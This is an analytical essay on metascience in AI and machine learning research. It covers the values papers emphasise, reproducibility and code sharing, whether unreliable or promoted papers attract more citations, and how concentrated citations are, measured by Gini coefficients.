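Authors write papers to win over reviewers, so the qualities they praise in their own work suggest what they think reviewers want. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) examined the 100 most cited papers from the leading conferences NeurIPS and ICML for 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. The study recorded, sentence by sentence, every quality that authors presented as desirable in their abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions.

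| Quality | Share of papers that emphasise it |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalisation (working on new cases) | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |

Reproducibility isn't among the six values, but novelty ranks last of them, and more papers emphasise building on earlier work than originality. The 85 percent of papers that emphasise quantitative evidence also shows that authors at least want to appear rigorous. Pairs of annotators agreed on 87 percent of their decisions about sentences. Their agreement on which values each paper held was 0.45 on a measure that discounts chance agreement, which the team calls moderate. Birhane and colleagues deliberately chose famous papers, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary ones. The percentages also describe what authors wrote, not how they spent their time.

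Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, extended the method to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. They labelled 1,032 sentences by hand and used word lists to classify the rest. Abstracts in AI subfields such as computer vision stressed performance, generalisability and novelty. Those in fields that combine computing with another subject, such as computational biology, mentioned openness more often and novelty less often, as one would expect if the two compete. Within abstracts, however, openness was among the values that most often appeared alongside others. The openness category is also loose, combining reproducibility with collaboration and plans for future work.

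In *State of the Art*, Gundersen and Kjensmo surveyed 400 papers from two general AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, held between 2013 and 2016. They listed the details a reader would need to reproduce an experiment, grouped under method, data and experiment. No paper documented everything, and on average papers gave only 20 to 30 percent of the details in each group. One of their six scores improved significantly over the period, and the others did not change. Gundersen later added that fewer than half of the papers explicitly stated the problem they were solving, and that few stated their objective. Stating the problem takes only a sentence, so lack of time can't explain all of these gaps. Habit and reviewers' indifference probably explain some of them.

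Those papers are now about ten years old, and sharing has become more common. Zhou, Brunke and Tao (2023), in *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?*, found that the share of papers with code at least doubled between 2016 and 2021 at major conferences in machine learning, robotics and control. Progress is slower in AI for healthcare. Wu, Wu and Sun (2026), in *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide*, analysed 2,610 papers in the field from 2018 to 2024 and found that 74 percent either relied on private data or did not share code. Sharing rose at the specialist conferences, but fewer than 20 percent of the papers from PubMed, a database of mainly medical literature, linked to code.

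Code sharing doubled in six years at conferences that kept asking for novel work, which suggests that the demand for novelty does not push out everything that helps others reproduce a result. But uploading existing code takes little effort. Repeating trials takes far more, and robot-learning papers still typically report few of them. The evidence fits a narrower claim, that competition for new results crowds out the more laborious kinds of checking and leaves room for the easier ones. Nobody has tested this directly, for example by recording how research groups divide their time.

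### Whether unreliable work attracts more citations

The pressure for novelty could do further damage if striking results that turn out to be wrong also earn their authors more credit. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) reported this pattern in 80 papers from three large projects that had tried to replicate published experiments. Of these, 41 came from psychology journals, 18 from economics journals and 21 from *Nature* and *Science*. Half replicated, by the same standard that SCORE used.

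By the end of 2019, the papers that replicated had received on average 153 fewer citations than the papers that failed to replicate. The gap was about 16 citations a year, and it did not close after the failures became public. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also found that only 12 percent of the citations to failed studies made after the replication projects had reported acknowledged the failure.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers and editors relax their standards when a result is interesting. Before the replications, experts bet on which studies would hold up, and they predicted the outcomes well. The papers the experts doubted most had more citations. Reviewers can probably spot doubtful results too, so they may have knowingly accepted some of these papers. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy say they can't test this explanation because they never saw the papers that journals rejected. Another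 limitation is that the replicators usually repeated only one of several results in each paper.

Raff (2022), in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, reanalysed the data and found no such penalty for reliable work. His main objection is that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used a Poisson regression, which assumes that the variance of a count equals its mean. The citation data had a mean of 438 and a variance of 504,639. Under the Poisson assumption, most papers should fall within about 40 citations of the mean, but the standard deviation was about 710 because a few papers had thousands of citations.

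With data this uneven, a couple of famous papers can create a gap by themselves. If we ignore differences between fields, the standard error of a comparison between two groups of 40 papers is about 160 citations, as large as the gap Serra-Garcia and Gneezy reported. Their analysis allowed for differences between the three projects, which makes the estimate more precise. They also used robust standard errors, a correction that remains valid when the variance exceeds the mean. Raff's objection to the Poisson assumption is therefore less damaging than the two numbers make it look, although the correction can be unreliable with only 80 papers.

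The choice of papers may matter more. Raff found 139 entries in the data and couldn't work out how they had become 80, even with considerable help from Serra-Garcia and Gneezy. The likely reason, based on their article, is that they included only papers whose results experts had bet on. That left out 59 of the 100 psychology replications, which is exactly the difference between 139 and 80. Psychology therefore makes up most of Raff's larger sample, and Serra-Garcia and Gneezy report that the gap within psychology is small and not significant. They say their overall result holds when they add nearly all of the missing papers.

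Raff reran the comparison in six ways, varying the statistical model, the citation database and the fields. None showed that papers that failed to replicate received more citations. With Google Scholar counts he found no relationship, and with Semantic Scholar counts he found that papers that replicated received more citations. He doesn't trust these six results either, because they combine fields with very different citation habits and explain almost none of the variation.

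He then built his own model, which follows each paper's citations year by year. It uses a negative binomial distribution, whose variance is

μ + μ²/φ

where μ is the expected number of citations and φ determines how much the counts spread beyond what a Poisson model would allow. For each field, the model estimates how much replicating successfully changes the citation rate:

log(μ) = β × R + b

R is 1 if the paper replicated and 0 if it didn't, b is the field's usual level, and β is the effect of interest. The estimate of β was indistinguishable from zero in psychology, economics and general social science, but positive in medicine.

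Raff found that, among the machine learning papers he had tried to reproduce, those he succeeded with had higher citation rates, and so did those with public code. This is the only part of the dispute that concerns AI, and its sample is weak. Raff chose the papers himself, largely because they interested him, and he also decided whether each attempt had succeeded. He was attempting reproductions, whereas the social science projects were attempting replications, though his article uses the two words interchangeably. A clearly written paper may be easier both to rebuild and to cite, whether or not its claims are true. Other researchers can't repeat his analysis exactly, because he added noise to the data he released so that nobody could easily identify who wrote the papers he had failed to reproduce.

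There is also evidence against Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's finding that a failed replication doesn't reduce a paper's citations. In *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) followed 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate. They estimated that the published failure reduced citations by an average of 14 percent over 14 years, and that the reduction grew with time. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had only one to four years of citations after each project reported, so they could easily have missed such a slow decline. Even so, 14 percent is a small reduction for a result that other researchers couldn't confirm.

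The claim that unreliable work gets more citations therefore looks weak, and no one has shown that it holds in AI. But the crowding-out argument doesn't depend on it. Even if reproducible and irreproducible papers are cited equally often, a student who spends three months reproducing a paper gets little credit, because the citations go to the original authors.

### Citations as a clue to reproducibility

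The wording of a paper's citations might reveal more about its reproducibility than their number, because a researcher who tried the method and got a worse score than the original may say so when citing it. Software could collect such remarks without anybody repeating the experiment. *Can citations tell us about a paper's reproducibility?* (2024) tests this on papers from the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenges, in which volunteers try to reproduce published work. The researchers trained classifiers to find passages that bear on reproducibility and judge whether they are positive or negative, then compared those judgements with scores for how well each paper had reproduced.

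Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that only 12 percent of citations to failed results mentioned the failure, which suggests that the signal will often be faint, at least in social science. It may be stronger in machine learning, where citing authors often run the earlier method as a baseline. Silence would still be hard to interpret, because authors who list the shirt paper among recent work on cloth have no reason to comment on whether the robot works.

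### Whether shared code brings citations

If openness attracts citations, researchers have a selfish reason to make their work easier to check. Wu and colleagues report that healthcare AI papers with both public data and shared code received on average 110 percent more citations than papers with neither. Zhou and colleagues found that high-impact papers in machine learning, robotics and control generally came with code, which is consistent with Raff's results.

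Sharing could plausibly cause citations. If the shirt group releases its software, other laboratories can use it as a baseline, and each one that does will cite the paper. If they can't run the method, they will probably compare their robots with a different one. But, as with reproduction rates, the groups that share may be more careful or better funded, and their papers would be well cited anyway. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* reports that NeurIPS papers with more readable abstracts also tend to have more citations, and researchers who take care over their abstracts probably take care over the rest of their work too.

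Wu and colleagues' data collection could also exaggerate the premium. They took citation counts for PubMed papers from a tool that uses US government data, and counts for conference papers from Semantic Scholar or Google Scholar, which cover more publications. Conference papers were also much more likely to share code and use public data, so part of the 110 percent could come from this wider coverage. To identify shared code and public data, the team searched for links to sites such as GitHub and for the names of well-known datasets. When they checked 30 papers by hand, the search had correctly identified code sharing in 87 percent and public data in 77 percent. These errors could shrink the premium, because mislabelled papers make the two groups look more alike.

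The average can also mislead because citations are so uneven. Among papers with at least one citation, 24 percent shared code, compared with 53 percent of those with 300 or more. Most papers had fewer than ten citations whether or not they shared code, and Wu and colleagues concede that individual academics may not notice a difference. An ordinary author deciding whether to spend a week tidying code for release therefore can't count on doubling the paper's citations.

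Researchers could test whether sharing code brings citations by studying a conference that starts to require it. They could compare citations to its papers from just before and just after the change, and use a similar conference without the rule to account for other trends. This would be a better test than comparing authors who chose to share with authors who didn't. If sharing itself brings citations, the rule should increase citations even to papers whose authors would rather have kept their code private.

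## How concentrated citations are

Most of the healthcare AI papers that Wu and colleagues studied had fewer than ten citations, while a few had hundreds. Citations in computer science have been this uneven for decades. Two recent studies that used the Gini coefficient seem to disagree about whether they are becoming more uneven.

### Calculating a Gini coefficient

Suppose a small workshop publishes five papers, which receive 0, 2, 3, 5 and 90 citations. The mean is 20, although four of the five papers have five or fewer. To calculate the Gini coefficient, we rank the papers from least to most cited and number them from i = 1 to n. If paper i has cᵢ citations and the mean is μ, then

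G = Σ (2i − n − 1)cᵢ / (n²μ)

The term in brackets is a weight, which is negative for the lower half of the ranking and positive for the upper half.

| Rank (i) | Citations | Weight (2i − 6) | Citations × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | −4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 5 | 90 | 4 | 360 |

The last column adds up to 366, and n²μ is 25 × 20 = 500, so the coefficient is 366/500, or about 0.73. If every paper had 20 citations, the weights would cancel and the result would be 0. If one paper had all 100, the coefficient would be 0.8, the highest value possible for five papers. Larger sets can get closer to 1.

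The coefficient does not depend on the total number of citations. Multiplying every paper's count by ten would still give 0.73, so a low value can mean that most papers are cited often or that hardly any are.

It also depends on whether researchers include uncited papers. Without the uncited one, the workshop's coefficient falls to 0.67. In general,

G = u + (1 − u) × G꜀

where u is the share of papers with no citations and G꜀ is the coefficient among the rest. Now suppose the uncited paper receives its first citation. Across all five papers, inequality falls slightly, from 0.73 to 0.72. Someone who counts only cited papers would see it rise from 0.67 to 0.72, because a new paper has joined that group at the bottom.

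A high coefficient isn't always a bad sign either, because scientists score highly if they write a few extremely influential papers among many ordinary ones. In *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities*, Frahm and Shepelyansky (2026) calculated it for the papers of individual scientists. Yann LeCun scored 0.91, and about seven of his 658 cited papers account for more than half of his 495,000 citations. Fifteen Nobel laureates averaged 0.81, and the two physicists themselves scored 0.59 and 0.62.

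### Skew before deep learning

In *The skewness of computer science*, Franceschet (2009) followed 9,140 journal papers and 9,013 conference papers from their publication in 1999 until August 2009. The conference papers came from authors in ten leading countries.

| | Journal papers | Conference papers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean citations | 11.7 | 4.3 |
| Median citations | 4 | 0 |
| Uncited | 21% | 56% |
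| Share of papers that took over half the citations | 7% | 3% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.73 | 0.88 |

About half the gap between the two coefficients comes from the uncited papers. By the formula above, the coefficients among cited papers alone are about 0.66 for journals and 0.73 for conferences. One conference paper with 2,707 citations accounted for 7 percent of the conference total.

Citations are similarly concentrated in other sciences. Albarrán, Crespo and colleagues (2010), in *The Skewness of Science in 219 Sub-Fields and a Number of Aggregates*, counted the citations that 3.7 million journal articles from 1998 to 2002 received within five years. In the average subfield, 69 percent of articles had fewer citations than the mean, and the top 10 percent received about 45 percent of all citations. These shares varied little between subfields, so a skewed distribution alone is not evidence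 of a problem in AI.

The concentration of citations also makes the literature easier to check. In Franceschet's conference sample, the 270 most cited papers received more than half of all citations. At Raff's median of 53.5 days per successful reproduction, reproducing them would take one person about 40 years, or 100 people about five months.

### Seven AI conferences

Ma, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?*, collected citation counts for 60,406 full-length papers that seven leading AI conferences accepted between 2014 and 2024. The Gini coefficients mostly fell between 0.6 and 0.8. The formula in their text divides by nμ instead of n²μ, which would give the five-paper workshop an impossible 3.66. Their results are all below 1, so they presumably used the standard formula.

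The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) had the highest average, 230 citations per paper, but its median was only 35. About 27 percent of its papers had more than 100 citations, and about 3 percent had at least 1,000. A hiring committee that assumed a typical ICLR paper had the average number of citations would overestimate its citations more than sixfold.

A single paper can distort an average. NAACL, a language-processing conference, had a mean of 163 citations per paper and a median of 26. In 2019 it published the paper on Google's BERT language model, which has tens of thousands of citations. Removing one paper with 100,000 citations from NAACL's 2,540 papers would lower the mean to 124 and barely change the median.

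Ma and colleagues found that citations at most of the conferences were most evenly spread around 2019 to 2021, while the conferences were expanding, and then became more concentrated again. The calculation may exaggerate the recent increase because the yearly citation counts stop at 2024. Papers from the latest conferences had little time to be cited, and uncited papers raise the inequality coefficient.

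IJCAI, one of the oldest AI conferences, had the lowest coefficients. Ma and colleagues attribute this to uniformly low citation counts rather than an even spread of influence. IJCAI papers averaged 37 citations.

The study also concludes that citations have not kept pace with the number of papers as conferences have grown. This is harder to trust because the reported values of its measure, the growth in citations divided by the growth in papers, go as low as −5, while the published formula can't give a negative result.

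### Computer science since 2017

Lu and colleagues found a sharp rise in citation concentration among 7.2 million English-language papers from 1990 to 2025, drawn from the open catalogue OpenAlex. The Gini coefficient for citations was about 0.60 until 2017, climbed to a peak of 0.69 and then eased slightly. OpenAlex's yearly citation records are incomplete before 2012, so the flat period before the rise covers only about five years, which is too short to show that 0.60 was the normal level.

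The two studies can both be right, because they measure different things. Ma and colleagues measured how unevenly citations were spread among the papers of one conference. Lu and colleagues included every computer science paper cited in a given year, whatever its age or venue. The paper that introduced the Transformer, for example, appeared at NeurIPS in 2017, so in the conference study it can increase inequality only among NeurIPS papers. In the study of the whole field, it is counted alongside all other cited papers in every year that it is cited. A few old papers that keep collecting citations can therefore make the field more unequal even if each new batch of conference papers is no more unequal than the last.

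Combining conferences also widens the spread of citations because their averages differ, from 230 citations per paper at ICLR to 37 at IJCAI, for example. Franceschet saw a similar effect in the papers from 1999, where the standard deviation of citations was 1.8 times the mean within one magazine, Communications of the ACM, and 2.7 times the mean across all journals.

Another complication is that Lu and colleagues left out uncited papers, so their coefficient can rise when more papers get a first citation, as in the workshop example. If authors now write longer reference lists, some of the increase from 0.60 to 0.69 could come from obscure papers receiving one citation each, which would mean attention had spread. Distinguishing this from a real increase in concentration would require knowing how many papers went uncited each year.

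### Narrowing topics

To find out whether researchers are also trying fewer ideas, Lu and colleagues picked out the ten most distinctive keywords in each abstract, meaning words that are prominent there but rare elsewhere. They calculated a Gini coefficient for how often papers used each keyword. It barely changed from 1990 to 2017, even after AlexNet, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 over the next eight years. The result was similar with five or fifteen keywords per abstract.

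AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40 percent to more than 55 percent over the same period, which could explain some of the narrowing. When more papers are about AI, more of them share AI's vocabulary, even if the work within AI is as varied as before.

Many researchers have also changed fields. Lu and colleagues sorted authors each year into AI, systems or theory, and counted 918,862 changes of field, about 54 percent of them into AI. That share is less striking because there were only three fields, but AI also gained more people than it lost every year. The team describes those who switched to AI as mostly mid-career, but puts the peak at 31.8 years after first publication, when many researchers are close to retirement.

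The evidence that topics have narrowed since 2017 is fairly good, because the keywords, the publication shares and the changes of field all show the same trend.

### Whether breakthroughs exhaust ideas

Lu and colleagues go further, arguing that each breakthrough uses up new ideas faster than the one before. To test this, they treated every noun in a title or abstract as an idea. A noun counts as established in a given year if it appears in at least ten papers that year and at least ten the next. It "dies" after three years without meeting that standard, but can come back.

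They divided the years into three periods, before 2012, from 2012 to 2017 and after 2017, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the number of living nouns in each:

L(t) = n₀ + K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here n₀ is the starting level, n₀ + K is the ceiling, r is the speed of growth, and t₀ is the year of fastest growth. From some later year t_d, the model multiplies the curve by e^(−r_d(t − t_d)), so the number of living nouns can fall below the ceiling at rate r_d. The size of that fall measures exhaustion. It was modest after AlexNet and severe after the Transformer. In the most recent years, after large language models took off, the number began to fall before it reached the new ceiling.

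Nouns are a rough substitute for ideas. "Transformer" and "attention" were ordinary words in engineering and computing long before 2017, so the most influential idea of the period may never have counted as a birth, while every popular product name would have. The team got similar results when it repeated the analysis with phrases instead of single nouns, and with different software. Using phrases solves part of the problem, because it can detect new terms made of old words, such as "large language model".

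The curve is a bigger weakness because it has six adjustable parameters, and there are at most six yearly counts from 2012 to 2017. A curve that flexible can fit almost any six points closely, so a good fit in that period is little evidence that the model is right.

The last years of the data cause another problem. To qualify, a noun needs ten papers in the following year too, and the team downloaded the catalogue in December 2025. No noun can therefore qualify in 2025, and any 2025 papers missing from the catalogue would keep some from qualifying in 2024. Unless the analysis leaves those years out, the total will fall regardless of what researchers are doing, because old nouns keep dropping out while few or no new ones are added. Lu and colleagues call the period since 2022 "too thin" for a definitive claim.

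The same pattern appears in structural biology, both after a new way of imaging frozen molecules and after AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The pattern is therefore less likely to be peculiar to computer science, but it could still be an artifact of counting nouns.

Even a real decline in new words might do no harm if the field is only in a phase of what Kuhn called normal science. The three breakthroughs in the study came about five years apart, in 2012, 2017 and around 2022, so the gaps between them have not grown. AI systems have also improved quickly since then. The claim that breakthroughs exhaust ideas is therefore much less well supported than the claim that topics have narrowed.

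### A simulation of reviewing rules

The settings that Lu and colleagues chose for their simulation show why it is only an illustration of what reviewing rules can do. It runs for 120 rounds. In each one, five prolific scientists submit about 20 papers apiece and 95 others submit about two. A scientist's chance of being picked as a reviewer is proportional to how well the paper's topic matches their taste, multiplied by

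w = 1 + ρk

where k is the number of papers the scientist submitted and ρ is the strength of the rule that people who submit more must review more. If we ignore the matching of topics, the five prolific scientists do about 5 percent of the reviewing when ρ is 0, 31 percent when it is 3 and 34 percent when it is 15.

Three reviewers score each paper, and the top quarter get in. The score is

5 − 0.2 × (distance from the author's speciality)² − 1.5 × (distance from the reviewer's taste)² + noise

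The first distance represents quality, assuming that people do their best work in their own speciality. Reviewers' taste counts 7.5 times as much as quality. After each round, scientists move towards the topics of their own papers, and they move further towards those of accepted papers than rejected ones.

The five prolific scientists also start close together on the map of topics, while the others are spread widely. With these settings, it is unsurprising that stronger rules pull the accepted papers towards the five. If prolific authors worked on very different topics, giving them more reviewing might not narrow the range of accepted papers.

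Real data can't settle the question yet. Conferences adopted these rules only recently, and Lu and colleagues point out that the boom in language models began at about the same time and would hide any effect the rules had.

### Figures for robotics

Albarrán and colleagues counted 3,208 robotics journal articles from 1998 to 2002. The 227 articles with at least eight citations, 7 percent of the total, received 38.5 percent of all citations. Thirty-nine percent of the articles received no citations within five years, compared with 34 percent in AI journals. These figures are old and leave out conferences, where much robotics research appears, but they are the closest available. No study seems to have published a recent Gini coefficient for robotics papers as a whole.

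These numbers imply a Gini coefficient above 0.55. It would have been 0.55 if the top 7 percent had shared their citations equally and the other cited articles had shared the rest equally, but citations were unequal within both groups.

According to *The Sustainability Gap in Robotics* (2026), researchers posted more than 3,100 robotics papers on arXiv in the first three months of 2026, up from 80 in the first three months of 2015. Zhou and colleagues charted citations to papers from ICRA, a leading robotics conference, for 2016 to 2021. Their charts omit outliers, so they don't show how concentrated the citations are. The group released its data, so others could calculate the coefficient.

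In the neighbouring subject of event cameras, which some robots use to record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of taking whole pictures, Cohen and Marcireau (2026) measured how concentrated citations to datasets are. Their paper, *LAND*, covers 423 datasets, nearly all for such cameras or similar sensors. The Gini coefficient for citations to these datasets reached 0.65 in 2025, its highest level. Some of the rise over the years comes from the growing number of datasets, because only one was public until 2015, and the coefficient is always 0 for one dataset and at most 0.5 for two.

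Cohen and Marcireau see the inequality as a sign that researchers keep making new datasets and seldom reuse most of the old ones. But results are easier to compare when everyone uses the same few datasets, which is why Corke and Donoho want fields to have common tasks. The typical paper in the study cited only one dataset, so it is hard to know whether its method would work on the others.

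## Whether publicity raises citation counts

Suppose a popular account on X links to the shirt group's preprint the day after it appears, and the paper later collects its 400 citations. Some of the people who cited it may have found it through that post, but the account's owner may have picked a paper that would have done well anyway. Branch, Côté and colleagues (2024) call the second explanation "good papers are good" in *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion*.

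Journalists and social media users favour highly cited papers. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) examined 20.9 million journal articles from 2012 to 2019. News outlets covered only 3.3 percent of the articles, and those in the top 10 percent of their field and year by citations were 3.8 times as common in the news as in the literature. Twitter users shared 27.5 percent of the articles and also preferred heavily cited ones, though less strongly. The preference appeared even in coverage from the year of publication, so people weren't just following citation counts. They may have spotted good papers early, or their attention may have brought the citations.

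### How researchers separate promotion from quality

One approach is to match each promoted paper with a similar unpromoted one. The shirt paper's match might be another paper on cloth from the same conference and year, by a group with a similar record. If the promoted papers still receive more citations, the characteristics used for matching can't explain the gap, but unmeasured ones could. For example, a curator may notice that an idea is timely, which no database records.

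In a natural experiment, an accident decides which papers get publicity. The publicized papers aren't necessarily better than the rest, so a gap in citations suggests that publicity caused it. Such accidents are rare and may affect only a few papers.

In a randomized trial, researchers choose by lot which papers to promote. With enough papers, the promoted and unpromoted groups will be about equally good, timely and well written, even if nobody can measure those qualities. But a trial tests only the promotion it uses, so the effect of a post from a journal with 400 followers is poor evidence of the effect of a post from an account that a whole field reads.

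### Two accounts that share AI papers

Weissburg and colleagues used matching to study AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, the two curators they defend. They collected complete records for more than 8,000 papers that the pair shared between December 2018 and October 2023. The pair shared half of these within 24 hours of their appearance on arXiv.

Each control came from the same venue and year as the shared paper and had a similar number of authors. The team also matched the h-index and total citations of the first author and the most prominent author within broad bands. From the remaining candidates, it chose the paper whose title and abstract were closest in topic, as judged by a language model.

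| Curator | Shared papers with a control | Median citations, shared papers | Median citations, controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| AK | 6,890 | 24 | 14 |
| Komatsuzaki | 955 | 31 | 12 |

Because these are medians, a few enormously cited papers can't have produced the gap, despite how concentrated citations are.

The matching has weaknesses. The team lacked reliable data on authors' institutions, so a paper from a famous company could have a control from a little-known university. AK shared more papers by the robotics researcher Sergey Levine (85) than by anyone else, and his papers would find readers without AK. Topics don't always match closely either. In one published pair, the shared paper describes Microsoft's worldwide system for scheduling AI jobs, while its control describes a platform for machine learning on tiny devices.

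Weissburg and colleagues therefore tried to correct for hidden differences by using the scores that conference reviewers had given the papers. A good paper should earn both higher scores and more citations, whereas a post on X should affect only the citations. Any gap in scores between shared papers and controls then indicates a hidden advantage, which the team can subtract:

effect = (Y₁ − N₁) − (Y₀ − N₀)

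Y is the share of papers with many citations and N is the share with high review scores. The subscript 1 stands for shared papers and 0 for controls. In an invented example, 60 percent of shared papers and 41 percent of controls have more citations than the overall median, a gap of 19 points. If 54 percent of shared papers and 50 percent of controls have above-median review scores, the correction subtracts that 4-point gap and leaves 15 points.

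Before the correction, shared papers were more likely than controls to be in the top half by citations (by 19 percentage points), the top quarter (by 16 points) and the top tenth (by 9 points). The corrected effects were smaller, but their 95 percent intervals all stayed above zero. Scores were available for only 939 of the 7,222 pairs.

### What review scores miss

The correction works only if the hidden qualities that attract citations raise review scores by the same amount. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) give reason to doubt this in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. As programme chairs of NeurIPS 2014, they sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, and each accepted only about half of the papers that the other did. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports a similar result when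 the conference repeated the experiment.

To see where the disagreement came from, Cortes and Lawrence divided every reviewer's score into three parts:

score = f + b + ε

Here f is the opinion of the paper that reviewers share, b is how generous the particular reviewer is, and ε is that reviewer's personal view of the paper. With b removed, f and ε contributed almost equally to the variance, at 1.28 and 1.27, so about half of the variation between papers' scores came from individual taste.

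Seven years after the conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up the citations of all 414 accepted papers. The correlation between reviewers' scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05, so scores did not measurably predict citations. Scores were more predictive among the 680 rejected papers they traced, where the correlation was 0.22. Even so, one rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Among accepted papers, the best predictor of citations was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers confident and also attracts citations.

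Weissburg and colleagues matched papers by venue, so they mostly compared papers that conferences had accepted, the group for which the 2014 scores were uninformative. If the two curators can recognise papers that people will want to cite, and the scores don't reflect that quality, correcting for the scores won't remove its influence. Much of the remaining effect could then come from good selection rather than publicity.

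Most later studies find that review scores predict citations only weakly. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.15 for papers accepted by ICLR from 2019 to 2023, which would account for about 2 percent of the variation in citations. For NeurIPS from 2021 to 2023, it reports 0.09 to 0.10. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) reports 0.17 for ordinary accepted papers at ICLR in 2020, and about zero for papers selected for talks. The main exception is *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), which found 0.43 among accepted papers, but its whole sample, including rejected papers, was only 126.

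*How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) compared papers that their own authors had ranked high with papers that authors had ranked low. The high-ranked papers received about twice as many citations, among both accepted and rejected submissions. Authors know their own work unusually well, but a curator who reads preprints every day might also notice things that review scores miss.

### When chance decided the publicity

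In 1978 a strike stopped the New York Times from selling papers for 12 weeks, although it still printed a reduced edition for the record. Its journalists kept choosing New England Journal of Medicine articles to cover, but readers never saw the coverage. The sociologist David Phillips used the strike to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the newspaper's choice of articles, according to a press release from his university (UCSD, 1991). Articles that the Times covered in 1979, after the strike, received 73 percent more citations in their first year than similar articles from the same issues, and they kept an advantage for ten years. Articles chosen during the strike had no such advantage.

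The university overstated this result by saying it disproved the idea that the Times merely picked out articles that would have done well anyway. The journal appears weekly, so the strike spanned about 12 issues, and the newspaper wrote about only some articles in each. With so few articles, a real advantage could easily have gone undetected.

arXiv's mailings to physicists and astronomers provide a larger natural experiment. Each weekday's mailing lists new preprints in roughly the order of submission, starting with those that arrived just after the previous day's cutoff at 4 p.m. Eastern time. Each entry includes a full abstract, so readers may see only two papers before they have to scroll. Many astrophysicists therefore submit in the first few minutes after the cutoff.

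Haque and Ginsparg (2009) studied 23,165 astrophysics preprints from 2002 to 2004. Those submitted within ten minutes of the daily cutoff had a median of 20 citations, compared with 9 for those submitted more than half an hour after it. Authors seem to be good at judging which of their papers are worth hurrying to submit. But on some days few people hurried, and papers reached the top three places in the day's listing without their authors trying. These papers had a median of 12 citations, compared with 9 for papers in places 10 to 40. One day of prominence apparently raised citations by about a third over the following years.

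In first place alone, the total citation advantage was 83 percent, and papers that were there by accident had an advantage of 44 percent. The accidental advantage was 38 percent in one branch of particle theory and 71 percent in another. This is probably the best evidence for AI, where researchers also follow preprints closely and the audience is largely people who write papers.

Other publicity in physics has brought smaller gains. Antonoyiannakis (2021), in *Does publicity in the science press drive citations?*, compared ways in which editors highlight articles from Physical Review Letters. Editors choose cover images mainly for their looks, not the importance of the research. Papers featured on the cover had about five extra citations after three years and ten after seven, though the later figure was not statistically significant. Papers with expert commentaries, which editors commission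 for work they consider important, had 58 extra citations after seven years. The difference suggests that the quality of the chosen papers affects citations more than the publicity does, although the choice of covers is only roughly random, since authors who draw beautiful figures may also explain their work well.

### Randomised trials outside AI

Branch and colleagues were 11 life scientists who had an average of about 15,000 Twitter followers when they started. Each chose a journal, such as *Coral Reefs* or *Polar Biology*. Ten times, a coordinator drew five new articles from that journal at random, and the scientist posted about one of them. The other four served as controls, giving totals of 110 promoted articles and 440 controls.

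In the five journals with download data, readers downloaded the promoted articles 3.9 times as often as the controls on the day of the post and 2.6 times as often the next day. After three years, the promoted articles averaged 8.6 citations in Web of Science, against 8.0 for the controls, and 13.4 in Google Scholar, against 12.0. These differences of 7 and 12 percent were small enough to be due to chance.

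The posts may still have had an effect. The published p-values imply that the trial is compatible with anything from a loss of 10 to 15 percent in citations to a gain of about a third. The team estimated that gains of the observed size would become statistically significant with 330 promoted articles for Google Scholar or 770 for Web of Science. Including controls, the larger trial would need almost 4,000 articles, as Times Higher Education's *Social media posts about research ‘fail to boost citations’* (2024) noted. But trials of these sizes would have only about an even chance of detecting the effect. Reaching the usual 80 percent chance would take roughly 670 promoted articles for Google Scholar and 1,600 for Web of Science.

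Other medical and scientific journals have also run trials. Branch and colleagues review several, and *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing* describes another.

| Trial | Articles | Promotion | Difference in average citations | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch and colleagues | 550 | One post by a scientist | +7% or +12% | No |
| Public health journal | 130 | Journal's blog, Facebook and Twitter | +13% | No |
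| European cardiology journals | 694 | Twitter posts and a day of free access | +12% | Disputed |
| Headache journal | 48 | Press releases, graphics, posts and more | +11% to +19% | In two of three databases |
| Neurosurgery journal | 177 | One post by the journal | −25% | No |

The cardiology result has the statistical problem that Raff raised about replication and citations, and a reanalysis that allowed for how widely citation counts vary found no significant gain. A trial in chest surgery reported a much larger effect, but an outside reanalysis found none, and the original team stands by its result. Four of the five trials in the table show a gain of roughly 10 percent, which is consistent with a small real effect. In the neurosurgery trial, promoted articles averaged about a quarter fewer citations, probably by chance, since a single post is unlikely to reduce citations that much.

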